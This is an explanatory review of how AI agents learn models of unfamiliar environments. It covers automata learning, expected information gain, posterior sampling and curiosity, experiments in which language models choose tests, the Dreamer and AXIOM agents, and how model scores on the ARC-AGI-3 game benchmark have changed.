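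In the lamp example, too, the answers to the five membership queries are consistent with a lamp that burns out at the hundredth press, and only the equivalence query rules this out. But a learner that knew in advance that the lamp had just two states could stop after those five queries. If it could also watch the lamp throughout one run, it could learn the rule in four actions with no resets. It would wait, press, wait and press again, and see the lamp stay lit, go out, stay out and light up.

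### What a passive learner cannot identify

Suppose an agent learns about the lamp only from recordings of people who press the button at most once. The lamp stays lit in every recording without a press and ends up dark in every recording with one. These recordings are consistent with a button that toggles the lamp, but also with one that turns it off for good, in which case the language would be "words with no a's".

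The two rules agree about every word with at most one a, so even a million recordings leave the odds where they were. A rule is *identifiable* if the available observations can tell it apart from its rivals, and here neither rule is. A single test of aa would identify the right one. (If the button does turn the lamp off for good, the agent will need a reset to use the lamp again.)

A language model would probably predict that the button toggles, because its training data describes many lamps. That prediction may well be right, but the recordings don't support it any more than the rival explanation.

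Murphy (2026) argues in *Model Discovery Agent* that passive data typically cannot identify a model with hidden variables, while interventions can separate explanations that fit the passive data equally well. Passive data fall short when they leave out the actions that would distinguish those explanations. If some of the people in the recordings had pressed the button twice, a passive learner could have identified the rule as well as an active one. An agent also doesn't always need to identify the mechanism, since one that will never press twice can use either rule. Murphy therefore scores learned models on their predictions for new experiments and does not require them to recover one true mechanism.

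### Language models on hidden automata

Menaged and colleagues tested whether language models can learn hidden automata from queries, as L* does. They generated 80 automata with two-letter alphabets, 20 at each of four sizes, and gave six language models the same two kinds of query. For each automaton, a model could use up to twice as many queries as the better of L* and TTT had needed. When a model proposed a wrong automaton, it received a short counterexample. This wasn't always the shortest one, because that would also have revealed that the proposed and hidden automata agreed on every shorter word.

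The classical algorithms solved all 80 automata. With two or three states, several of the models succeeded fairly often. At four or five states, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 85%, Gemini 3 Flash solved 15%, and the three models that ran without a reasoning mode (which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers) solved none. At eight or nine states, no model solved more than 25%. That is 5 of only 20 automata, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 47%. Even in its successful runs at that size, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 46% more queries than TTT.

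To find out why the models failed, Menaged and colleagues took the answers each model had collected and ran three older algorithms on them that learn automata from fixed data. If any algorithm recovered the hidden automaton, the model had gathered enough information but failed to use it, and the team counted a reasoning failure. Otherwise they counted a planning failure, meaning the model had asked the wrong questions. All six models failed in both ways, and most of the weaker models' failures were planning failures. The split may overstate planning failures, since a better algorithm might have recovered some automata that these three missed.

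The models also wasted more queries as the runs went on. A query counted as uninformative if it repeated an earlier one or proposed an automaton that earlier answers had already ruled out. After about 60 steps, even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most consistent model by this measure, made uninformative queries about 20% of the time, which the classical algorithms never do. A larger budget helped some models a great deal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved none of the tasks with as many queries as the better classical algorithm, but 55% with twice as many.

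It seems unlikely that the models were reproducing L* from their training data. None of them produced the same sequence of queries as a classical algorithm, and for 92.5% of the automata, Gemini 3.1 Pro used more equivalence queries than L* ever would. It learned the language of words containing at least one b with three equivalence queries and no membership queries.

The experiment probably understates what current agents can do. At each step, the models saw their earlier queries and the answers but not their earlier reasoning, and preserved reasoning has made a difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. They also could not run code, and an agent that could might have implemented L*. The main test included no GPT model with reasoning. The team tried one on four automata, one of each size, and saw no sign that it would do much better, but that sample is too small to tell. Stronger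 models have come out since, but a search of preprints in October 2026 found no repeat of the experiment with them.

### Expected information gain

L* works because automata have a known form. For other environments, an agent needs a general way to compare possible experiments, and the usual choice is *expected information gain*, which Murphy traces to a 1956 paper by Dennis Lindley. It uses entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, which measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of zero. In the form used by Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, the expected information gain of an experiment x is:

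EIG(x) = H(beliefs now) − expected H(beliefs after seeing the result of x)

For each possible result, the agent calculates what its posterior would be. It then averages the entropy of these posteriors, weighting each by the probability of its result. The calculation is short for the lamp if the agent starts by giving each rule a probability of 50%.

| Experiment | If the button toggles | If it turns the lamp off for good | Expected information gain |
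|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Lit | Lit | 0 bits |
| Press once | Dark | Dark | 0 bits |
| Press twice | Lit | Dark | 1 bit |

The first press by itself can't show which rule is correct, because both rules predict the same result. If the agent scored only its next action, it would have no reason to press, so the agent has to score sequences of actions.

Noise lowers the expected information gain. In the door example, a push opens the door 90% of the time under the push rule and 10% of the time under the key rule. At even odds, either result would leave the agent 90% confident in one of the rules. That leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the expected gain is 0.53 bits. At odds of 99 to 1 for the key rule, the expected gain from the same push is only 0.025 bits. An agent with a strong inherited belief will therefore put a low value on a test that could correct it. If the agent gives the push rule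 a probability of zero, the expected gain is zero.

Most agents have to consider more than two hypotheses. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) splits the expected gain into information about which family of models is right and about the numbers inside the model. With the lamp, the first part would cover whether the button toggles, and the second how often a press fails to register. There are also usually too many possible experiments to score, so in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a language model proposes a limited number and the system scores only those.

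Expected information gain doesn't account for how much an experiment costs or how dangerous it is. For example, the most informative experiment available might be to smash the last glass. Igoe and colleagues treat all experiments as equally costly, which they acknowledge is a limitation.

### Posterior sampling and curiosity

In *posterior sampling*, the agent starts each episode by picking one hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and acts as if it were true. It then updates the probabilities based on what it sees. This avoids calculating information gain. The idea goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson.

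Suppose the agent at the door fetches a key whenever it picks the key rule, and a key always works, so fetching one teaches it nothing. At odds of 99 to 1, it will push the door about once in 100 episodes. If that push opens the door, the probability of the push rule rises to 8%, and the next push comes after about 12 more episodes. After a second opening, the agent pushes nearly every other time. An agent that chose actions only for information would have pushed immediately. Posterior sampling is slower here, but it puts little effort into unlikely hypotheses. It can also miss easy opportunities to learn. If a sign beside the door states the rule, the agent may never read it, because reading the sign is not the best way through the door under either hypothesis.

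A third method, *curiosity*, rewards the agent for reaching situations that its world model predicts badly. This reward is easy to compute, even for a large neural network that has no explicit list of hypotheses, and it draws the agent towards things it has not yet learned. The method fails when the agent meets random noise. A screen of static is as hard to predict on the thousandth viewing as on the first, so the agent can collect rewards forever by watching it.

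An agent can find an outcome hard to predict and still learn almost nothing from it. Suppose an agent starts by treating every bias of a coin as equally likely. The first flip has an expected information gain of 0.28 bits. After 50 heads in 100 flips, the expected gain from another flip is about 0.007 bits, but the agent's prediction loss on that flip is still a full bit because it cannot predict a fair coin. Rewarding the agent for information gain, or for lasting improvement in its predictions, removes its incentive to seek out noise. Cowsik and colleagues rejected prediction difficulty as a reward for self-play to avoid this incentive. But an agent cannot always tell in advance what is noise, since the output of a short program can look random until someone finds the program.

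### How language models choose experiments

Language models often test their guesses in ways that could not prove those guesses wrong. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven models a version of a game devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960. The player sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6, and tries to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Suppose the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the player guesses "numbers rising by two". Proposing 8, 10, 12 has no information gain because it gets a yes under both rules. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would distinguish the rules because it gets a yes only under "any increasing numbers".

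Most models proposed many more triples that fitted their current guess than violated it, and models that did this less tended to find the rule more often. Jhaveri and colleagues then gave the models instructions that psychologists had developed for people, such as to choose a triple that is the opposite of the last one in some respect. For the six models with a reasoning mode, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Results without a reasoning mode were mixed, and one instruction reduced Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33% to 10%.

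Testing triples that fit the current guess can be useful. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, such a triple can get a "no" and refute the guess. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the hidden rules in their study were generally broad. In general, it is better to test cases where the rival hypotheses disagree.

People do not always find this easy either. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), 306 adults had to work out which of four objects activate a machine, and whether it needs all of those objects or any one of them. With 16 possible sets of objects and two rules, there are 32 hypotheses, or 5 bits of uncertainty. Testing one object alone first leaves 9 hypotheses if the machine turns on, a gain of 1.8 bits, and 23 if it stays off, a gain of 0.5 bits. (This assumes that a machine with no activating objects never turns on.)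 When the machine needs two objects together, it stays off whenever they are tested singly, which is always the less informative result. This helps explain why both people and models needed more tests under the "all" rule.

GPT-5 found the full answer under that rule in 22 of 24 trials, compared with 34 of the 51 adults who chose their own tests. The other five models did worse, and DeepSeek-chat succeeded once. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally fell short of the top human players, but they defined top players as those who made no mistakes, so no model could have been more accurate.

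The same study compared people who chose their own tests with people who watched a recording of someone else's. Under the "all" rule, 69% of those who chose identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (Geng, Arumugam and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in GPT-4o, which had to work out hidden programs, formal languages and equations. Its performance stopped improving after about 10 randomly chosen examples, while a Bayesian algorithm continued to improve up to 100. Letting GPT-4o choose its own queries helped more than giving it the data from queries another copy had chosen.

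An ideal Bayesian reasoner would learn as much from the recording as from choosing the same tests itself, since the observations are identical. These gaps therefore reflect how people and GPT-4o process evidence. Learners who choose a test may learn more from it because they already have a particular question in mind. The copy of GPT-4o that received the data also skipped the written analysis between queries, so part of the difference may come from having less opportunity to reason. The comparison is worth repeating with a current model, because agents increasingly learn from one another's logs.

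Igoe and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on real biological data. Each task included a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces a gene's activity in a line of cancer cells, and 16 related experiments whose results the agent could reveal one at a time. When the team simply asked a language model to choose, the first experiment reduced uncertainty by at most 0.062 bits on average, compared with 0.023 bits for a random choice. They also built a system that calculates expected information gain. For each candidate experiment, it estimates the chance of a supportive result, simulates one supportive and one unsupportive result, and calculates how much uncertainty each would leave. Its first choices reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits.

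The comparison favours the new system somewhat, because the team measured every system's gains with their own trained model, which tends to change its probabilities too much in response to evidence. The new system was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 when measured by the probability each gave to the correct conclusion as the results came in. A version of the team's model trained to give well-calibrated probabilities chose no better than the others when the team asked it to pick an experiment directly. Its better judgement of evidence helped only when a separate procedure used its probabilities to calculate the gain.

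Murphy's system divides the work similarly. A language model proposes candidate models of the environment, and conventional software fits them, weighs them by Bayes' rule and chooses the experiment for which their predictions differ most. In simulations of chemical reactions, blood glucose and neurons, the system needed fewer experiments to reach a given accuracy than a language model that chose its own experiments and predicted the results directly. Murphy notes that the two approaches used different amounts of computation.

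Murphy's system also addresses a weakness of information gain, which can only rank experiments by how well they separate the hypotheses an agent already has. If all of those hypotheses are wrong, the agent may only be choosing between bad explanations. The system therefore checks its best model's predictions and prompts the language model for new candidates when the errors are too large. In one chemical example, it requested new candidates after 6 and 15 experiments, and a law added the second time sharply reduced the error. For another reaction, however, its best law after 15 experiments failed the benchmark's accuracy threshold, while a rival system's law passed.

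## How does an agent learn a model from its own experience alone?

L* is designed to find an automaton, and Murphy's system gets its candidate explanations from a language model. An agent that starts with random weights and has never trained on text or video has no such help. If it sees through a camera, its first observations are grids of numbers, so it has to learn how to describe its environment as well as how the environment changes.

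The agents Dreamer and AXIOM both learn a model from their own experience alone. Dreamer uses large neural networks with few built-in assumptions about what the agent will see. AXIOM is built on the assumption that the agent will see a few moving objects, and it usually learns faster than Dreamer in games that fit this assumption.

### How Dreamer works

Danijar Hafner and his collaborators have developed several versions of Dreamer since 2019. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2025) describes the third, DreamerV3. DreamerV3 consists of three neural networks: a world model, an *actor* that chooses actions, and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow from a given state. They learn by repeating the following cycle.

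1. The actor plays in the environment, and the agent stores each observation, action and reward.
2. The world model compresses each stored observation into a short code. It also keeps a running memory of the steps before.
3. From the memory alone, the world model predicts the next code. From the memory and the code together, it predicts the reward and whether the episode will continue, and it reconstructs the original observation.
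4. Training adjusts the world model's weights to reduce the errors in these predictions.
5. Starting from stored moments, the actor practises inside the world model for about 15 steps at a time, without touching the environment. The critic learns to predict the total reward, and the actor learns to choose actions that increase it.
6. The improved actor returns to the environment and collects new experience.

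At each step, the world model's training minimises a sum of three errors:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred is large when the model gives a low probability to the observation, reward or ending that actually occurred. L_dyn measures the gap between the code predicted from memory and the code computed after seeing the observation, and training reduces this gap by improving the prediction. L_rep measures the same gap, but training reduces it by making the computed code easier to predict. This could make the codes uninformative, because the easiest code to predict is one that is the same for every observation. Dreamer avoids this by giving L_rep a small weight, by ignoring the gap once it is below about 1.44 bits, and by requiring the codes to contain enough information to reconstruct what the agent saw.

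In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an earlier version of the paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested which of these signals matter. Dreamer's performance depended mostly on reconstructing observations and less on predicting rewards. This helps when interaction is limited, because an agent may go thousands of steps without a reward but gets a new observation at every step.

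The practice runs cover only a short time, so the critic has to estimate what comes after them. Its training target at step t is:

R_t = r_t + γc_t[(1 − λ)v_t + λR_(t+1)]

Here r_t is the predicted reward, v_t is the critic's estimate, and c_t is 1 if the episode continues and 0 if it ends. λ sets how much the target relies on the practice run versus the critic. The discount γ is 0.997, so a reward 333 steps away counts for about 37% of its value.

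Practice uses computation but none of the interaction budget. In the Minecraft experiment described below, Dreamer trained on each real step about 32 times. If each of those passes began a 15-step practice run, the actor took 480 imagined steps for every real one. Hafner and colleagues found that Dreamer needed less interaction when it trained more on each step or used a larger network. An agent given a new goal can also keep its model of how the environment works and relearn only what to do, as Oh (2026) points out in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*.

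### DreamerV3 in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig and build in a randomly generated world of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to gather wood, craft a series of tools, smelt iron and dig deep underground. This takes experienced players about 20 minutes. According to Hafner and colleagues, DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds without recordings of human play or a curriculum of easier tasks.

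Dreamer needed much more practice than a person does. Each agent played for 100 million environment steps. At 20 steps per second, that is about 58 days of game time, although the 2023 paper gives about 100 days. Scientific American (2025) quotes Hafner as saying that Dreamer takes around nine days of continuous play to find a diamond. That is probably elapsed real time, because each training run took 8.9 days on one graphics processor with 64 copies of the game running at once.

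All ten agents found at least one diamond during training, but even at the end they found one in only 0.4% of episodes. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) suggests that Dreamer's memory may be too short for such long tasks. Still, Dreamer averaged 9.1 out of about 12 points, while the best of the three other algorithms that Hafner and colleagues tested averaged 7.1 and never found a diamond.

In each episode, the agent earned one point the first time it obtained each of twelve items on the way to a diamond. Dreamer relies heavily on these intermediate rewards because, with a discount of 0.997 per step, a reward 20 minutes away is worth practically nothing. The developers also provided simplified crafting actions and a list of what the agent was carrying. With this help, the agent knew what was worth collecting, but it still had to learn from play what a pickaxe does to stone.

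### DayDreamer and physical robots

A robot can't easily practise for 58 days, as a video game character can. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) tested whether an earlier version of Dreamer could learn on real robots without a simulator. They started a four-legged robot on its back. It rolled over within 5 minutes, learned to stand about 20 minutes later, and was walking after about an hour. The team then began pushing it with a pole, and within 10 minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones.

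A robot arm took longer to learn to move balls from one bin to another using camera images. It made little progress for two hours, but within eight hours it was moving 2.5 balls a minute. Wu and colleagues describe this as approaching the performance of people using a joystick. Two algorithms without a world model learned only to pick up a ball and drop it in the same bin.

These experiments used far fewer actions than Minecraft. At 20 actions a second, an hour of walking practice is 72,000 actions, and eight hours with the arm at 2 actions a second is 57,600. The tasks were also much shorter, and people had broken the walking task into stages. The robot earned reward for straightening its legs only once it was nearly upright, and for walking only once it was nearly standing. The learning curve for walking comes from a single training run, so it doesn't show how often an hour of practice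 would be enough.

Others have since built on this approach. *DreamerNav* uses world models to steer robots through indoor spaces where things move, and *FOCUS* uses an object-centred world model for robotic manipulation. But Yang (2026) observes in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* that work in this tradition has tended to learn a separate model for each task. Yang would prefer one general world model in which agents do most of their practice, corrected by occasional real interaction.

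### How AXIOM works

AXIOM, from the company VERSES and several universities, uses no neural networks. The paper *AXIOM* (2025) describes its world model as four *mixture models*, which explain data as coming from several groups, called components.

The *slot mixture model* finds the objects. It treats each object as a patch with a position, a colour, a width and a height, and assigns each pixel to the patch that best explains it. The *identity mixture model* sorts these objects into types by colour and shape, so that what the agent learns about one red ball applies to other red balls.

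The *transition mixture model* holds a collection of simple motions, such as falling or sliding left, which all objects share. Each motion is a linear rule:

x_(t+1) = Dx_t + b

Here x lists an object's features, including its position and velocity, and D and b are numbers that AXIOM learns. For a ball in free flight, the new position is the old position plus the velocity. A bounce needs a different rule. The *recurrent mixture model* predicts which rule will apply next and what reward will follow, based on the object's position and type, the nearest other object and the agent's action.

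AXIOM starts with few components and adds more as it plays. For each new piece of data y, it calculates how well each existing component explains y. It creates a new component if the best of these scores, measured as an expected log probability density, is below:

log p₀(y) + log α

Here p₀(y) is the density that an empty component would give y, and α controls how readily the model grows. Suppose p₀(y) is 0.01 and α is 0.1, so the threshold corresponds to a density of 0.001. While the ball flies freely, the free-flight rule gives its next position a density of 0.5, and AXIOM updates that rule. When the ball first hits the paddle, the same rule gives its new position a density of only 0.00001, so AXIOM adds a new motion rule after a single bounce. AXIOM updates its probabilities after every frame, using an approximation to Bayes' rule, and doesn't store old frames for later training.

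This would soon produce many components, so every 500 frames AXIOM tries merging pairs of them in the recurrent model. It keeps a merge that improves a score based on the model's predictions of rewards and motions. For example, the player may lose a point when the ball hits the bottom of the screen at the far left, and again when it hits near the middle. At first, these two events are separate components. After merging them, AXIOM can predict a penalty between the two spots, even where the ball has never landed.

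### AXIOM's results after 10,000 steps

The AXIOM team wrote ten simple games and compared AXIOM with DreamerV3 and BBF, giving each agent 10,000 steps per game. BBF is a deep reinforcement learning agent that learns which actions lead to reward without building a world model. The scores below are the total reward over all 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs, so an agent that learns early has longer to collect points. In the last column, a person tuned AXIOM for each game by setting the distance at which objects affect each other, so AXIOM didn't have to learn it.

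| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM with distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 | −76 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 34 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −18 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −22 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 | 234 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 | 209 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 189 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 231 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 | 192 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 | −38 |

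Standard AXIOM had the highest average in six games, tied for first in two and came last in Cross and Drive. *AXIOM* says the agent matched or beat both rivals in every game, but these averages contradict that. The agent's lead in Impact was small compared with the variation between runs, but its leads in Gold and Hunt were very large. It often reached most of its final performance within 5,000 steps. In games where the deep learning agents still played no better than chance after 10,000 steps, they eventually improved with more practice.

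Much of AXIOM's success in Gold and Hunt came from merging components. Without merging, its scores fell to 45 and 48. AXIOM normally chooses plans by adding their expected information gain to their expected reward, but it scored higher in eight of the ten games without the information gain. Several of these differences were small, but in Cross the score rose from −68 to −7. The team explains that searching for information can lead the agent into states where it loses points, and that it may not have time to win them back within 10,000 steps.

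### What stronger assumptions buy

AXIOM begins with most of the structure that Dreamer has to learn.

| | DreamerV3 | AXIOM |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a scene | Codes that a network learns | Objects with a position, velocity, colour and size |
| How things move | Whatever a network can learn | A collection of linear motions |
| What affects an object | Anything in the codes and memory | Mainly its own state, the nearest object and the agent's action |
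| Adjustable numbers in the ten-game test | 420 million | 0.3 to 1.6 million |
| Range of tasks attempted | Over 150, including robot simulations and Minecraft | Ten games with simple graphics |

Comparing the two versions of AXIOM isolates the effect of one extra assumption. With the interaction distance already set, AXIOM beat both rivals in all ten games. But someone had to find a good distance for each game, and if they tried several, the 10,000 steps don't include the interaction used in those trials.

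Stronger assumptions also limit where an agent can learn. The team designed the games around objects of a single colour that move smoothly and seldom interact, which suits AXIOM well. AXIOM might treat a striped ball as several objects. It would also have trouble with the button that controls a lamp across the room, because it mainly considers the nearest object. It also cannot revise some of its assumptions. It assigns a probability of exactly zero to an absent object reappearing, so it would presumably have to treat an object that comes back as a new one.

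AXIOM uses colour to identify objects, an assumption that can help at first and mislead later. When the team changed the objects' colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated them as new types and had to relearn how they moved, so its score dipped before recovering. The team could prevent the dip by making AXIOM identify objects by shape alone, but this gave it knowledge about the change that it hadn't learned from play.

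Dreamer's generality is much better established. It used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, while the AXIOM team acknowledge that people designed their system's assumptions by hand and leave Atari games and Minecraft to future work. AXIOM's results are good evidence that a few correct assumptions about objects can save thousands of steps, but they don't show how it would do in an environment that someone else had designed.

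### Knowing what the model has not learned

A learned world model is least reliable where the agent has little experience, so it helps if the agent can tell which of its predictions rest on little experience. Suppose it has pulled one lever twice and another 100 times, and each lever worked half the time. Its best prediction for both is 50%, but it is much less certain about the first. If it began by treating every success rate as equally likely, the standard deviation of its posterior is 0.22 for the first lever and 0.05 for the second.

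AXIOM keeps posteriors, so it can represent the difference between real randomness and lack of experience, and it uses those posteriors to calculate information gain. A single neural network usually can't represent this difference. DreamerV3's world model, for example, can predict that an outcome is random, but it has only one set of weights, and its predictions don't show whether the uncertainty comes from real randomness or from too little experience.

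A common remedy is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same experience from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the agent has plenty of data and often disagree where it has little, because there they have to extrapolate. The spread of their predictions is therefore a rough measure of what they haven't learned. The measure is rough because the networks share their data and usually their design. For example, if the agent has only tried green doors, and all opened, every network may confidently predict that a red door will open too.

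### How a planner exploits errors

Even random errors become a serious problem when an agent searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward. Suppose an agent knows one route well and correctly expects it to earn 10 points. There are also 100 untried routes, each really worth 5 points, and the world model's estimates for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3. Each untried route has only about a 5% chance of looking better than the familiar one, but there is a 99% chance that at least one of them does. The best-looking route will have an estimated value of about 12.5 on average, so the agent will almost always choose an untried route and earn 5 points instead of 10.

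Comparing more plans makes this worse, because the agent becomes more likely to find one whose predicted reward is far too high. Training an actor inside a world model involves the same kind of search. Wu and colleagues prevent one form of the problem by not letting the actor's training change the world model. Otherwise, training could raise the predicted reward by inflating the predictions, without improving the actor's behaviour. Keeping practice runs short also helps. If each predicted step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a 15-step run is free of errors 86% of the time, but a 100-step run only 37%.

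An agent that can act is further protected because it can try the route. When it gets 5 points instead of 12.5, it adds the result to its stored experience and the model improves. The agent then loses only one trial to the mistake, unless the route does harm that can't be undone. An agent that learns only from a fixed set of records can't correct its model this way, and Yang notes that, according to theory, such agents should be pessimistic about what they are uncertain of.

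A simple pessimistic rule is to subtract twice the standard deviation from each estimate. The tempting route then scores 12.5 − 6 = 6.5, so the agent keeps to the familiar one. But the rule would also reject a real shortcut worth 14, which would typically score only 8. To encourage exploration, the agent can instead add a bonus for uncertainty, based on the same standard deviation.

### Learning from recordings without acting

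*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduces Dreamer 4, a successor to Dreamer that learned the Minecraft diamond task without playing the game during training. It learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, more than the roughly 1,400 hours that each DreamerV3 agent collected for itself. The paper's reason is that using a half-trained policy on a physical robot is often impractical, since someone has to keep it safe, reset the scene and supply rewards. The recordings include the players' actions, so Dreamer 4 could learn what those actions do, but everything it learned this way was inherited from the contractors' play.

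Recordings can also be useful in much smaller amounts. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by one young child, along with the words people spoke nearby. When they gave the network a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This is good evidence that a learner can connect many words with objects using a small part of one child's experience. But the network didn't choose where to look or what to touch. The recordings also didn't label the child's movements as actions, so if a cup fell over in the video, the network had no record of whether the child meant to push it.

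## What do language models do when a new environment contradicts their training?

Unlike Dreamer and AXIOM, a language model starts a new game with expectations from the many games described in its training data. Much of the evidence about what happens when a game contradicts them comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that people designed to be unlike existing ones. No leading model reached 1% on it when it came out in March 2026, but by November several scored above 97%.

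### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 turn-based games that an in-house studio made by hand. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, although a game may allow only some of these actions. Nothing changes between turns, so the agent can think for any length of time before acting. Nobody tells it the rules or what counts as winning.

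The designers tried to assume only core knowledge, the basic expectations about objects, space and goals that Spelke attributed to infants. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed, and considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as the two separate solutions combined.

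Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that works as a tutorial. ARC Prize has published 25 of the games, uses 55 semi-private ones to test commercial models, and reserves another 55 for a competition. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them solved it. Humans can solve 100% of the games in this sense, but a typical person may not be able to finish every one.

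The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. If a person needs h actions to complete a level and the agent needs a, where a is at least h, the agent's score for that level is:

S = (h/a)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An agent that beats the baseline can earn a small, capped bonus. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first is worth 1/21 of the score and the last 6/21, so an agent that finishes only the first level, the tutorial, gets at most about 5%. As with the interaction budget defined earlier, reasoning and tool use inside the model do not count as actions.

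This makes a middling score hard to interpret. An agent could score 30% by finishing every level using about 1.8 times as many actions as people do, or by matching people on less than a third of the material and failing the rest.

### How models failed in spring 2026

In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models to find out why. ARC Prize wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so its explanations come from a separate run that prompted it to describe its thinking. The analysis doesn't count how often each kind of failure occurred.

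The most common failure was noticing what an action did without turning that into a useful rule. In the game cd82, the player has to copy a target picture by turning a bucket the right way and then applying paint. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth action that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. Both observations were correct, but it never combined them, and it scored 0%. The player isn't told the goal, so Opus 4.7 may have misunderstood what counted as winning more than how the game worked.

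Training had a clearer influence when models mistook an unfamiliar game for a known one. The game ls20 is about key combinations, but GPT-5.5 took it for Breakout, an arcade game in which a ball knocks out bricks. Models also misidentified other games as Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban or Pong, and wasted actions on things that matter only in those games. The official prompt may have encouraged this, because it began with the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

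Mistaking a new game for Breakout needn't do much harm, because a few moves without a bouncing ball should overturn even a confident belief. But the model then needs a better idea. In a game called ar25, GPT-5.5 mentioned the correct rule, that pieces move as mirror images, but didn't settle on it and went on to suggest Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. Its training seems to have influenced both which rules it considered and how likely it thought they were, so giving up one familiar game could simply lead it to another.

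Opus 4.7 also finished the first level of ka59, in 37 actions, while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to win anyway. The second level required matching shapes and pushing objects, but by then the model's theory had become "click each target to fill it", and it never recovered. Opus 4.7 carried on as if the first win had confirmed its theory. If the false theory and the true rules both made that win likely, the likelihood ratio was close to 1, and the win should hardly have affected the model's confidence.

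Starting with a correct theory didn't guarantee success either. In ar25, Opus 4.7 recognised the mirrored movement by its fourth action and won the first level. At step 227, on the second level, it discovered that the line of reflection could also move, but it still ended up with false rules about punching holes.

ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 considered more ideas but struggled to commit to any. Advice to consider more alternatives might therefore help Opus 4.7 but make GPT-5.5 perform worse.

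### The rise in scores

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | Standard |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% | Not stated |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% | Not stated |
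| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% | Not stated |

A *harness* is the software that gives a language model observations, memory and tools. The November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't identify the harness used. It was probably the Provider Adapter, because the 99.95% listed for GPT-6 is in line with Astra's result on that harness.

The early and late scores are not strictly comparable, even on the Standard harness, because ARC Prize changed the prompt before testing Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5% (*Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*). The new prompt explicitly invites models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because of the cost, and they might have scored somewhat higher with the new prompt. But the prompt change could hardly account for the 30.16% reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Opus 5 also completed five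 public games that no model had beaten before, although ARC Prize had time to test it at only one level of reasoning effort.

Not every recent model has improved this much. In November, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an older benchmark in which the solver infers a rule from examples, but only 2.55% on the games. Evidently, a model can be good at inferring rules from examples it is given and still be bad at finding them by acting.

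### What each harness preserves

The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. Between requests, a model keeps any notes it writes in its visible replies but loses its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses *compaction*, which condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can keep using it.

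OpenAI had pointed out the difference in July. According to IT之家's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, at most 42 grids would fit within that limit. One public game has a level that takes people about 50 actions, so a model could lose its record of how the level began before finishing it.

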